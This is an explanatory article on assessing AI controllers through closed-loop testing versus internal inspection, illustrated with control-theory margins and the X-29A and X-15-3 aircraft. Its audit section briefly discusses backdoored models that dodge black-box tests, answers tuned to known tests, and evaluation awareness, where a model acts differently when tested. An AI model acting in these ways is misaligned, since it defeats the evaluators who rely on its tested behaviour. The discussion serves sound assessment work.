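# Assessing the safety of an AI controller from its closed-loop behaviour or from its internal computation

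## Feedback loops, stability margins and two ways to assess a controller

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements of a system and chooses actions that change it. Engineers call that system the plant, whether it is an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a computer network. The plant and controller form a closed loop when each action affects the next measurement. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) explains that simple cause-and-effect reasoning works badly in a loop because the plant and controller each influence the other. The behaviour of the loop depends on both, so a controller that looks harmless when tested alone can make its plant oscillate until it breaks.

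AI systems now act as controllers in many such loops. To judge whether one is safe, an assessor can test its closed-loop behaviour by connecting it to its plant, disturbing the loop and measuring the response. The assessor can also examine its internal computation by studying the code, the internal signals and the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes. Neither method is always enough, and whether one is enough depends largely on what the assessor may assume.

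Cruise control is an everyday example of a feedback loop. The car is the plant. The controller compares the measured speed with the speed the driver has set, and opens or closes the throttle. On a hill, the car slows a little, the controller gradually removes the error, and the speed overshoots slightly at the top. If the controller reacts too strongly or too late, its correction arrives when it is no longer needed, the next correction has to undo the first, and the speed swings more widely each time.

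An AI agent that works on a computer has the same structure. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex runs. The software sends a language model a prompt that contains the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before it produces its final message. The plant is the computer with its files, and the controller is the model plus the software around it, which developers call the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) instead treats the harness itself as the controller, since the model can correct itself only through the feedback that the harness supplies.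 On either view, testing the model alone does not test the whole controller.

### Stability and its margins

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* defines a system as stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and the responses to separate inputs add up. The stability of a linear system does not depend on the input signal, which makes it unusually easy to test.

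If a linear system is stable and its behaviour stays constant over time, a sine wave that enters it comes out as a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a shift in timing. A transfer function records both changes for each frequency as a complex number. The loop transfer function, L = PK, is the product of the transfer functions of the plant, P, and the controller, K, and gives the combined response once around the loop.

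The engineer Harry Nyquist found a way to determine a loop's stability from L. Suppose the loop is cut and a sine wave is injected at the cut. The controller acts on the target minus the measurement, which reverses the wave's sign, so the returning wave matches the injected one exactly when L = −1 at that frequency. If the ends were then rejoined and the injection switched off, the oscillation would sustain itself. This makes −1 the critical point, and the distance between L and −1 indicates how robust a stable loop is.

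The sensitivity, S = 1/(1+L), is the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. The loop suppresses disturbances where L is large, because S is small there, and amplifies them where L passes close to −1, because the denominator is close to zero. The largest magnitude of S over all frequencies is the peak sensitivity, Ms, and 1/Ms is the shortest distance from L to −1.

Two older measures ask how much one thing can change before a stable loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the loop's response can change. The phase margin is the shift in timing that the loop can tolerate, in degrees of a full cycle of 360. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, work both out for a plant P = 1/(s³+10s²+10s+10) and a controller that simply multiplies the error by 25. The variable s stands for complex frequency;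 setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the response at ω radians per second. The loop transfer function is

L = 25/(s³+10s²+10s+10).

Closing the loop puts 1+L in the denominator, so the loop's behaviour depends on the roots of s³+10s²+10s+35 = 0, which are −9.33 and −0.33 ± 1.91j. Each root contributes a term to the response, and that term dies away if the root's real part is negative. All three real parts are negative, so the loop is stable. After a disturbance it oscillates at about 1.91 radians per second, and the swings shrink by roughly two thirds every three seconds.

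Suppose the real plant responds g times as strongly as the model, so that the constant term becomes 10+25g. A cubic s³+as²+bs+c with positive coefficients has all its roots on the stable side exactly when ab is greater than c, which here means 100 > 10+25g, or g < 3.6. At g = 3.6 the polynomial factors into (s+10)(s²+10), and the loop oscillates indefinitely at √10 (about 3.16) radians per second, or about one cycle every two seconds. The upper gain margin is therefore 3.6, meaning that the loop stays stable if the plant responds less than 3.6 times as strongly as the designer assumed and nothing else is wrong. This example has no lower limit, because the loop stays stable however much the response weakens.

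The phase margin is 29.1 degrees, at 1.78 radians per second. One cycle at that frequency lasts about three and a half seconds, so 29.1 degrees corresponds to a delay of 0.29 seconds. If a slow sensor or a busy computer adds more delay than that, the loop goes unstable. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) treat the time a model takes to answer as a delay in the loop. A model that needs one second per answer would add more than three times the delay that the loop in this example can tolerate.

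Engineers commonly aim for a gain margin of a factor of two in either direction and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The example meets the gain target but not the phase target. For the same loop, S peaks at about 2.5 near 2 radians per second, so the shortest distance to −1 is about 0.40, below the 0.5 to 0.8 that Åström and Murray regard as reasonable.

The distance is worth checking separately because each classical margin allows for only one kind of error, while real plants differ from their models in gain and phase at once. In the example, a gain increase of about 23 per cent combined with a lag of about 23 degrees is enough to destabilise the loop. Seiler and colleagues' disk margins account for such combinations. Åström and Murray construct a more extreme loop with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees. Both margins are large, but the loop's distance to −1 is only 0.27,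 and it rings for a long time after every change of target.

All these numbers are properties of L, which an engineer can obtain in two ways: by multiplying P by K, if the equations for both are known, or by adding a test signal to the running loop and measuring the response, which requires neither equation. For a linear loop the two results should agree, and the measurement has the advantage of including whatever the equations left out.

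No such L exists for Codex, because a model's response to a prompt is not linear in any useful sense and the same prompt can produce different replies. Du and Chan try to apply the theory by treating a failed call to the model as a lost measurement and a hallucination, a plausible but false output, as a disturbance of limited size. If the underlying loop tolerates disturbances up to that size, the whole system remains stable in a practical sense. They offer this as a design template rather than a theorem, and they name the general lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. Somebody still has to establish the limit on the disturbance, which is difficult because even a short false statement in a plan can have large consequences.

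### What the assessor can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows terms from software testing to describe what an assessor can access. With black-box access, the assessor can only choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the assessor read a network's weights and activations (the signals inside it as it processes an input), compute how small changes would alter the output, and train the network further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words. Outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The paper also puts source code in this category, although a conventional controller's code is its internals.

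Usage varies most for "grey-box". Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes an assessor who can read this reasoning as having black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes the same assessor as having grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the grey-box investigator has logs, system prompts and records of tool calls, but no view into the model. Two "grey-box" assessments may therefore have almost nothing in common, so readers need a list of what each assessor could see.

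The importance of this difference in access is disputed. Casper and colleagues argue that a modern AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by sampling them, and that black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. Test results also depend on which questions the assessor asks, and a developer who knows the test can change the system's answers without fixing the flaw. Google told European legislators in 2021 that methods such as input/output auditing would always verify an AI system's performance better than direct access to source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Google's position is close to correct for a linear loop, because measurements of inputs and outputs give the stability margins and reading the code adds little. It is much harder to defend for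 a network with a backdoor, because testing may never include the input that triggers it.

### Proof and interpretation

White-box access makes possible two different activities that people often confuse. One is formal verification, which proves from a system's code or weights that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The derivation of the gain margin above is a small example. The inequality 100 > 10+25g covers every gain between 0 and 3.6, which no number of separate tests could do.

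The proof concerns the equation for the plant. If the real aircraft bends or heats up in ways the equation omits, it may still crash even though the proof is correct. The proof also requires somebody to have specified the property in advance. Related methods construct a controller to meet a formal specification. Eslami and Yu note in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) that these methods typically assume the specification, architecture and objectives stay fixed after design. An agent that picks its own tools and revises its own goals does not fit that assumption.

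Interpretability is an empirical science of what a network's internal activations represent and do. A researcher might find an activation pattern that appears whenever a model processes a false statement, then suppress it to see whether the model's answers change. The resulting evidence can be wrong, or can correctly identify one mechanism but miss another. Casper and colleagues expect interpretability tools to give stronger assurance about what a system knows and can do than questioning it would, though this falls short of proof. Interpretability can also reveal something that nobody thought to specify, which a verifier working from a list of properties will not find.

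### Enough evidence for which claim

Evidence is sufficient for a safety claim if, under stated assumptions, an unsafe system could not have produced it or had only a small, stated probability of producing it. An assessor must therefore specify the claim before judging whether the evidence is sufficient. AEF-1, a standard for external AI evaluations that Charnock and colleagues cite, similarly calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated".

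An assessor can check from outside whether a loop is stable near a given flight condition, provided the loop is close to linear there and does not change during the test. Its response to a well-chosen set of sine waves then determines L, which determines the margins. A loop with much smaller margins would have given different measurements. The test can be done in an afternoon and does not require inspecting the flight software.

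The claim "this system will never act harmfully" covers every input, every plant that the system might meet and all future time. Testing cannot prove it, because a system that does harm on a single untested input leaves the same test record as a safe one. Inspecting the system's internal computation cannot prove it either, because a proof would need a mathematical definition of harm and a model of the world in which the harm occurs, and nobody has these. In practice, assessors make narrower claims, about a failure rate, a list of forbidden actions or a limited range of conditions, and support them with assumptions.

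Five assumptions matter most. The first is that the controller's behaviour stays fixed over time. Eslami and Yu arrange controllers in five levels by how much they can change while running. At the first level, everything stays constant. At the second, agents adapt their parameters and accumulate memory. At the third, they choose among tools and strategies, at the fourth they rearrange their own workflow, and at the fifth they revise their own objectives. Adaptation and switching can each be safe alone but destabilise a loop when combined, so testing each mechanism separately may miss the problem.

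Memory has to be limited as well, because a ten-minute test can show only what a controller's memory does within ten minutes. Memory can also be hard to inspect. Bolin reports that when a conversation in Codex grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter list that includes an encrypted block, which carries the model's understanding forward. Someone who watches only the commands and their results cannot tell what the block contains.

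The tests must cover the operating envelope, which is the range of conditions the safety claim applies to. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model that engineers used for control design. The model matches the drives at low frequencies but diverges from them at higher ones, so a phase margin of 45 degrees may be ample for a slow loop around such a drive but too small for a fast one.

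Failures must also be frequent enough to observe. An agent that fails on one task in 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 independent test tasks without failing. Passing 1,000 tests is therefore weak evidence against a failure rate that could do great damage in a system with millions of users.

The last assumption is that the controller behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A cruise control has no input that distinguishes a test track from a motorway, but the text given to a language model in a test may contain signs that it is a test. The model could then detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Where the assumption fails, repeating the test does not help, because every repetition supplies the same signs.

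## The X-29A: stability margins measured in flight

The X-29A, an experimental American fighter with forward-swept wings, first flew in December 1984. Its airframe was so unstable that a flight control computer had to correct it continuously to keep it in the air. The test team knew the full control law, but relied on measurements of the closed loop to decide how far to push the aircraft on each flight.

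An aircraft is stable in pitch if extra lift, from a gust for example, acts behind its centre of gravity and so pushes the nose back down. On the X-29A the extra lift acted ahead of the centre of gravity and pushed the nose further up. The distance between the two points, as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width, is called the static margin. *Real-Time Flight Test Analysis and Display Techniques for the X-29A Aircraft* (Hicks and Petersen, 1988) gives it as −35 per cent at subsonic speeds, which means the extra lift acted about two and a half feet ahead of the centre of gravity. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) compares the aircraft to a reversed weather vane and gives margins of only −5 and −8 per cent for two earlier unstable research aircraft.

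In a linear model of the X-29A at Mach 0.90 and 8,000 feet, the airframe without active control has a pole (a root of the model's equations) at +5.12 radians per second. Because the pole is positive, a disturbance grows, in proportion to e^(5.12t), and doubles every 0.135 seconds. *Linearized Aerodynamic and Control Law Models of the X-29A Airplane* (Bosworth, 1992) gives the same doubling time. Within a second the disturbance would be almost 170 times as large, and a pilot could not correct such fast growth by hand. Three digital computers, each with an analogue backup, therefore read the sensors and adjusted the control surfaces 40 times a second.

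### Measuring a loop that nobody could open

The standard way to measure L is to cut the loop, inject sine waves and compare what comes back with what went in. Cutting this loop in flight would have destroyed the aircraft, but the layout of the control law made a cut unnecessary. Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, explain that the software added three feedback signals at a single point: pitch rate, vertical acceleration and the position of the canards, the small wings near the nose. It subtracted this total, y, from the pilot's processed command, r, to get an error, e. The control surfaces moved in response to e, the aircraft responded, and the sensors fed the result back as y. The ratio of y to e at any frequency is therefore the response once around the loop, which is L. Both signals were available in the software,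 so L could be measured while the loop kept running.

At each new combination of speed and altitude, the pilot steadied the aircraft, moved the stick sharply back and forth, tapped it, and then swept it from slow oscillations to fast ones. The sweep was the main test signal, or excitation. *Flight Test Techniques for the X-29A Aircraft* (Hicks, Cooper and Sefic, 1987) reports that the analysis used about 52 seconds of data at 40 samples a second. The aircraft radioed e and y to a computer on the ground, which used a fast Fourier transform to split each signal into its component frequencies. The computer then calculated L at each frequency from these components and plotted it over a curve that the engineers had computed before the flight.

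The engineers read the gain and phase margins from the plot, compared them with the predicted ones, and could clear the pilot to continue about 15 seconds after the manoeuvre ended. They stopped expanding the flight envelope if the gain margin fell to 3 decibels or the phase margin to 22.5 degrees. On the decibel scale, 6 dB is a factor of two and 3 dB a factor of about 1.4. Gera says an unexplained difference between measurement and prediction was also a reason to stop, even if the margins were adequate.

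At first the team analysed the data after landing. Hicks and Petersen report that this took one to three days and that each flight could test only one new point. With the real-time method, the team could clear two or three points per flight and fly up to four times a day. Gera and Bosworth (1987), in *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests*, describe the approach as novel and show that it worked on an aircraft this unstable.

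The predictions were mostly good. During the first seven months of flying, the measured gain margins were within 1.5 dB of the calculated ones, and the phase margins within 3 degrees. However, Hicks and Petersen describe a poor match at one flight condition, and the engineers had to change the overall gain of the pitch loop to restore adequate margins, which they did using the measured frequency response alone.

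Watching the aircraft respond to the stick might not have revealed such an error. Gera plotted the effect of a 25 per cent increase in loop gain and found it more obvious in the frequency response than in the aircraft's motion. In a simple feedback loop, the output equals the command multiplied by L/(1+L), where L is the loop gain. If L rises from 20 to 25, that factor rises only from 0.952 to 0.962, so a 25 per cent change in the plant changes the visible response by about one per cent. Bosworth likewise notes that the X-29A's high-gain control system tended to mask errors in the aerodynamic model.

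The test was partly grey-box because the engineers had to know from the control law that the pitch axis reduced to a single loop, and had to record e and y inside the software. An assessor with only the stick movements and the aircraft's motion would have measured FG/(1+L), where F is the filter that processes the stick signal and G is the response from e to pitch rate. Many combinations of F, G and L give the same result, so that measurement would not have determined the margins.

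Roll and yaw had no equivalent single point, because several signals and surfaces interacted. For those axes, *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems* (Burken, 1992) used singular values, which extend gain to several signals at once. The method can understate the margins unless the analysis also accounts for the form the errors can take.

Knowledge of the equations mattered most before the first flight, when there was no flight data. The decision to take off rested on wind-tunnel data, simulation, ground tests and analysis of the control law. After that, the team predicted roughly what would happen at the next speed and used each measurement to judge whether to trust the following prediction.

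### The margins at Mach 0.90

For military aircraft, the common targets of 6 dB of gain margin in either direction and 45 degrees of phase margin are formal requirements. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rebuilt Bosworth's linear models and calculated their margins. The values for the main digital control system come from these models and not from flight data:

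| Mach number and altitude | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak sensitivity, Ms | Gain margins (dB) | Phase margin (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.258, 4,000 ft | +1.51 | 1.3 | −9.6, +13.5 | 49.2 |
| 0.70, 20,000 ft | +2.86 | 1.8 | −8.6, +8.1 | 45.0 |
| 0.90, 8,000 ft | +5.12 | 2.7 | −6.8, +5.0 | 35.0 |

An unstable aircraft has two gain margins because it diverges if the controller's corrections are too weak and oscillates if they are too strong. At Mach 0.90, the model stays stable as long as its gain is between 0.46 and 1.78 times the design value. The phase margin is 35 degrees at 14.3 radians per second, which corresponds to a delay of 43 milliseconds, less than two of the computer's 25-millisecond cycles. Only the lower gain margin meets the usual requirement, and Grauer notes that the X-29 programme needed relief from the standard.

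The peak sensitivity Ms gives lower bounds on all three margins. The shortest distance between L and the critical point −1 is d = 1/Ms. At the frequency that determines the upper gain margin, L is a negative real number −x, with x less than 1, and raising the gain by a factor of 1/x moves L to −1. Since −x lies at least d from −1, x is at most 1 − d, so the upper gain margin is at least 1/(1 − d). By the same reasoning, the gain can safely fall to 1/(1 + d) of its original value. The phase margin φ is measured where L has magnitude 1. There the distance from L to −1 is the chord of a unit circle, 2 sin(φ/2), so φ is at least 2 arcsin(d/2).

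With Ms = 2.7, the smallest distance d from L to −1 is 0.37, which guarantees gain margins of +4.0 dB and −2.7 dB and a phase margin of 21 degrees. The actual margins are larger, but they describe L at only three frequencies. L is 0.60 from −1 at the frequency that sets the phase margin and 0.44 from −1 at the one that sets the upper gain margin. It comes within 0.37 at another frequency, and neither margin measures that distance.

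Disk margins make this danger explicit by letting gain and phase change together. Suppose an error multiplies L by the factor

f = (1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2),

where δ is any complex number of magnitude less than α. These factors fill a disk around 1, which corresponds to no error. The loop reaches instability when fL = −1, and solving that equation for δ gives 2(1+L)/(1−L). The disk margin is the smallest magnitude of this expression over all frequencies. For Seiler and colleagues' example loop, 25/(s³+10s²+10s+10), it is 0.46. That guarantees stability for gain changes between factors of 0.63 and 1.59, or for phase changes of up to 26 degrees, as well as for any mixture inside the disk. The loop's classical upper gain margin of 3.6 is more than twice the gain change that the disk margin guarantees.

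### A limit that no controller could remove

The X-29A's design teams argued for years about why nobody could meet the usual margins. The control engineer Gunter Stein later showed that the airframe itself accounted for much of the difficulty. He used a result by Hendrik Bode, which applies to a loop whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies:

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = πp,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity and p is the unstable pole. With several unstable poles, the right-hand side contains the sum of their real parts. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If the plant is stable, the right-hand side is zero, so any suppression at some frequencies requires an equal area of amplification at others. An unstable plant adds a further πp of amplification. A new controller can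 move that amplification to other frequencies, but it cannot get rid of it.

Stein turned this into a quick estimate by simplifying the shape of S. He let its magnitude rise in proportion to frequency until it reached Ms at a frequency Ω₁, stay at Ms up to Ωₐ, and equal 1 beyond that. Ω₁ marks roughly where good control performance ends, and Ωₐ is the highest frequency at which the hardware can usefully shape the loop. The area under the logarithm is then

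Ω₁(ln Ms − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln Ms = πp,

which gives

Ms = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ].

For the X-29 design point, Stein took p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second. The formula gives an Ms of 1.73, which guarantees a phase margin of only 34 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees requires an Ms of at most 1.31, which at the same bandwidths would need an unstable pole below about 2.5. This shows that the designers had very little room, although it does not prove that 45 degrees was impossible, because the actual phase margin can exceed the guaranteed value.

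Grauer confirmed that 40 radians per second was a sensible value for Ωₐ but found that Stein had explained it incorrectly. Stein attributed the limit mainly to bending of the airframe, and also considered the computer's sampling rate. NASA's documents list the first bending modes at about 70 radians per second, and the computer sampled fast enough for control well above 40. The actuators, which move the control surfaces, were the actual constraint because they began to lag at about 20 radians per second. In a model of the backup control system, the basic loop had an effective Ωₐ of about 25. Sensors and filters lowered it to 16, and a filter that advances the signal's phase then raised it to 40. The available bandwidth depends partly on the controller, whereas Stein had treated it as a property of the hardware.

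The correction limits how far we can rely on the estimate. For the Mach 0.90 case, Stein's bandwidths give an Ms of 1.61, while the detailed model gives 2.7. Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic research aircraft, and found it too imprecise to replace a direct calculation of the margins. Bode's equation is still exact, and it shows whether a different controller could avoid the trade-off, which flight tests of one controller cannot show.

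### What closed-loop data can identify

System identification means estimating a mathematical model of a system from its measured inputs and outputs. The X-29A team identified L well but had much less success with the airframe alone. The control law moved the canards, the wing flaps and the strake flaps at the tail together, so Hicks and colleagues could estimate only their combined effect during the first phase of testing. The team could still measure the pitch margins because they depended on that combined effect.

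A smaller example shows how feedback can hide a safety-critical fact completely. Let a plant obey

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise,

where y is the measurement and u is the controller's action. The controller applies u = −0.7y. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y(t+1) = (a − 0.7b)·y(t) + noise.

A plant with a = 1.2 and b = 1 and a plant with a = 1.9 and b = 2 both give a closed-loop coefficient of 0.5, so each disturbance shrinks by half at every step. With the same noise, the two loops produce identical recordings of y and u, however long an assessor watches, so they look equally safe.

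Multiplying the controller's gain by 2.2 gives u = −1.54y. The first plant's coefficient becomes 1.2 − 1.54 = −0.34, and its disturbances still die away. The second plant's becomes 1.9 − 3.08 = −1.18, and every disturbance grows by 18 per cent per step and alternates in sign. The gain margins are 9.9 dB upwards and 10.9 dB downwards for the first plant, but 6.3 and 3.8 dB for the second. Only the first meets a requirement of 6 dB in both directions, and the assessor cannot tell from passive observation which plant is in the loop. Reading the controller's code does not help either, because it confirms the original gain of 0.7 but does not give the uncertain values, a and b.

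An added test signal resolves the ambiguity. If the assessor adds a known signal r to the controller's action, so that u = −0.7y + r, the loop becomes

y(t+1) = (a − 0.7b)·y(t) + b·r(t) + noise.

A unit pulse in r now changes the next measurement by 1 in the first loop and by 2 in the second. Once b is known, a follows from the closed-loop coefficient of 0.5. A smaller signal disturbs a working system less but requires a longer test. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and r switches randomly between +1 and −1, about 100 steps determine b to within roughly 0.1. With a signal one tenth the size, the same accuracy takes about 10,000 steps. Switching the controller between two different gains would also distinguish the plants, because each gain gives a different closed-loop coefficient.

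Engineers use this kind of data in two main ways. The direct method fits a model to u and y as if there were no feedback. The indirect method first estimates the response from r to y, then uses the known controller to calculate the plant model. In the example, the indirect method calculates a by adding 0.7b to 0.5. If the true controller gain is 0.8, the result for a is too low by 0.1b, so the method depends on accurate knowledge of the controller's internals. The direct method does not need the controller gain, but it needs a good noise model because feedback makes u respond to past noise. With a poor noise model, engineers can attribute part of that response to the plant.

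In its simplest form, the direct method has a bias that matters for stability margins. In the X-29A's pitch loop, e = r − y exactly, because the software performed the subtraction. Suppose gusts and sensor noise add a disturbance v, so that y = Le + v. Let R and V be the power of r and v at some frequency. If r and v are unrelated, estimating L from the correlation between y and e gives, on average,

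(R·L − V)/(R + V).

This is a weighted average of the true L and −1. Noise therefore pulls the estimate straight towards the critical point, making the loop look less robust than it is. If the true upper gain margin is 5.0 dB and V is a tenth of R, the estimate is 4.4 dB. This bias is conservative, but random scatter in a short recording can shift the estimate in either direction.

If r disappears, then e = −y and the ratio is exactly −1, whatever the aircraft is like. The flight data show this effect above about 30 radians per second, where the pilot could not move the stick fast enough and the control system filtered out much of the input that remained. Bosworth reports that the measured gain there drifted towards 0 dB, the magnitude of −1, and advises readers to ignore that part of the curve. In Grauer's models, the upper gain margin at Mach 0.90 occurs at 30.5 radians per second for the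 backup control system, at the edge of the usable data, and at 25.9 for the main digital system, within the usable range.

NASA engineers later developed test signals that move several control surfaces at once. Each surface receives a multisine, which is a sum of sine waves, with its own set of frequencies. In a 20-second test of three surfaces, the first might receive 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35 cycles per second and so on, the second 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, and the third 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. Over the 20 seconds, the product of any two different sine waves averages to zero, so engineers can use a Fourier transform to trace each frequency in the response to the surface that received it. The feedback still moves all the surfaces in response, but in different proportions for each set of frequencies, so the engineers can separate their effects. They also choose the phases so that the peaks do not coincide,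 which keeps the aircraft close to steady flight. Hicks and colleagues describe an early step towards this method, a system that would let a computer on the ground command each X-29A surface separately.

The method assumes that the plant is close to linear and stays constant during the test. For a nonlinear plant, the size of the test signal matters as well as its frequency. Suppose the controller's action in the first plant above is limited to values between −1 and +1. As long as y stays below about 1.4, the limit has no effect and every measurement agrees with the linear theory. But if a large disturbance pushes y above 5, the next value is at least 1.2y − 1, which is larger than y, so y keeps growing. Tests with small signals would not reveal that threshold. Identifying a nonlinear plant therefore requires either excitation over the whole range that the safety claim covers or a model whose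 form is known to be correct.

The X-29A had a mild version of this problem. In one landing mode, the flap was already at its position limit, so it could move in only one direction. Bosworth found sharp jumps in the measured phase and attributed them to nonlinearities such as this one, which the linear model left out.

### What a cleared test point covered

A successful measurement showed that the pitch loop had adequate margins at one speed and altitude, with one set of control gains, and for movements about as large as those in the test. It covered frequencies up to about 30 radians per second. The team monitored bending of the wings and fuselage separately, using natural turbulence, taps on the stick and a rotating off-centre weight on the wing flaps to start the vibrations. The margin measurement would also miss an unstable mode that did not show up in e and y.

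The team had to assume that the margins changed gradually between test points, so it flew in short steps of Mach number, typically 0.05 at subsonic speeds, 0.02 near the speed of sound, where the aerodynamics change quickly, and 0.1 at supersonic speeds. Comparing the measured margins with predictions supported this assumption. If the model had matched the aircraft at the last several points, the engineers had some reason to trust it over the next step, and they stopped when it no longer matched.

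A certificate of this kind stops being valid when someone changes the controller. After the envelope expansion, Bosworth and Cox altered the pitch gains at two flight conditions to make the aircraft more responsive. They used models already validated with flight data and tested the new gains extensively in a nonlinear simulation. The pilots liked the result, but Bosworth and Cox discovered only by repeating the measurement in flight that the phase margin was significantly lower than predicted. The engineers suspected that the strake flaps had reached their actuators' maximum speed, an effect that the simulation was not accurate enough to predict. The new gains had barely changed the three individual feedback responses, but small differences among them had a large effect when the software added them together.

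## The X-15-3 accident: instability when the actuators reached their rate limit

The margins measured on the X-29A did not cover a change of gain or much larger movements. Both occurred in the last seconds before the X-15-3, an earlier research aircraft, broke up in 1967. The controller had raised its own gain to the maximum, and the tail surfaces were moving as fast as their actuators could drive them.

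The X-15 was a rocket aircraft that a B-52 released at 45,000 feet. It reached more than six times the speed of sound and altitudes above 350,000 feet, where control surfaces have almost no air to push against. A gain high enough to be useful there can make the control loop unstable in thicker air. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot chose among fixed gains. The third carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller built by Minneapolis-Honeywell, which adjusted its gains in flight.

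### How the MH-96 set its gain

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the electronics converted the stick's position into a desired rotation rate. They subtracted the measured rate, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the control surfaces accordingly. If the gain was high enough, the aircraft rotated as commanded at almost any speed and altitude.

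The controller found the highest usable gain by raising it until the loop containing the actuator began to oscillate slightly. A filter picked out that oscillation by its frequency, and a circuit compared its size with a fixed reference. A motor then turned the gain down if the oscillation was too large and up if it was too small, so the controller was in effect testing its own stability continuously. Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* gives the design aim as a gain margin of nearly zero in this loop. The MH-96 was therefore supposed to fly at about 0 dB all the time, whereas the X-29A team's lower limit was 3 dB.

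The gain was often wrong in practice. Turbulence, electrical noise and vigorous use of the stick all contain some energy at the filter's frequency, so they pushed the gain below its critical value, the value at which the loop starts to oscillate. A large, slow signal saturated the electronics and masked the small oscillation, so the gain climbed past the critical value.

Pilots seldom noticed this. They rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain system in thick air and better in thin air, and one pilot called it "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry. It still worked with half an inch of experimental coating on one side of the tail. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers had altered the aerodynamics so much that nobody could have flown it unaided. In 65 flights, beginning in December 1961, it had only two persistent failures. The accident happened on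 the 65th flight. The 64 earlier flights without a loss are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a loss rate as high as one flight in 22.

Engineers had already met two problems that later mattered, resonance in the tail and limit cycles. On an earlier flight, a stability system with much lower gain than the MH-96 had made the horizontal stabilisers, the tail surfaces that controlled both pitch and roll, resonate. The MH-96 therefore needed a deep notch filter, which removes a narrow band of frequencies. The filter also added phase lag, which caused limit cycles, oscillations that sustain themselves at a steady size. The designers reached a compromise only by lowering the controller's whole range of gains.

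The other problem was that the actuators could move the stabilisers at no more than 26 degrees per second. On a ground simulator that included the real control hardware, the aircraft followed a small roll command closely, but a large one drove the actuators to their rate limit, and the aircraft deviated far from the commanded motion and slipped sideways. NASA also describes two flights on which the pitch axis used up all the available surface movement, briefly leaving the pilot without roll control. The flight record of one of them shows that a modest pitch command, with some roll, was enough to cause this loss of control.

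### The flight of 15 November 1967

The pilot was Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, put his release from the B-52 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc. The arcing sent electrical noise through the aircraft until 10:33:53.

The noise repeatedly drove the MH-96's gain down. This also affected the reaction controls, small rockets that turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for its control surfaces. They switched on when the average gain rose above 90 per cent and off when it fell below 60 per cent. Thompson and Welsh report that the rockets were off for nearly all of the ballistic part of the flight, and that Adams had no instrument that showed this.

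From 10:31:40, Adams rocked the wings for an experiment and banked further than planned. The nose began to drift slowly to the right. The aircraft passed its peak, about 261,000 feet, at around 10:32:51. At 10:33:05 he switched to a second stick that controlled the rockets directly. He apparently misread an attitude instrument that had two display modes, and steered further off course. Ground control told him at 10:33:25 that he was in "real good shape". By the time the aircraft had descended to 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at about Mach 5.

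Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01. His large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, so the gains in all three axes rose to their maximum. At 10:34:30, at about 120,000 feet, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. The gain should have fallen as the air quickly thickened. Instead, at 10:34:37, both stabilisers began to swing together through 20 degrees at their maximum speed, and could no longer damp or control the aircraft in pitch or roll. The X-15-3 began to break up 17 seconds later, at about 60,000 feet, and Adams died. According to Jenkins (2000), he was the programme's only fatality.

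### Why the rate limit adds delay

An actuator at its rate limit moves at constant speed, whatever the size of the command. A sine-wave command with amplitude A and frequency ω has a greatest speed of Aω, so an actuator with rate limit R can follow it as long as Aω is less than R. In the X-15-3's final oscillation, the actuator took 0.77 seconds to travel 20 degrees at 26 degrees per second. A full cycle therefore took 1.54 seconds, which makes ω about 4.1 radians per second. At that frequency, the actuator could follow commands with amplitudes up to 6.4 degrees.

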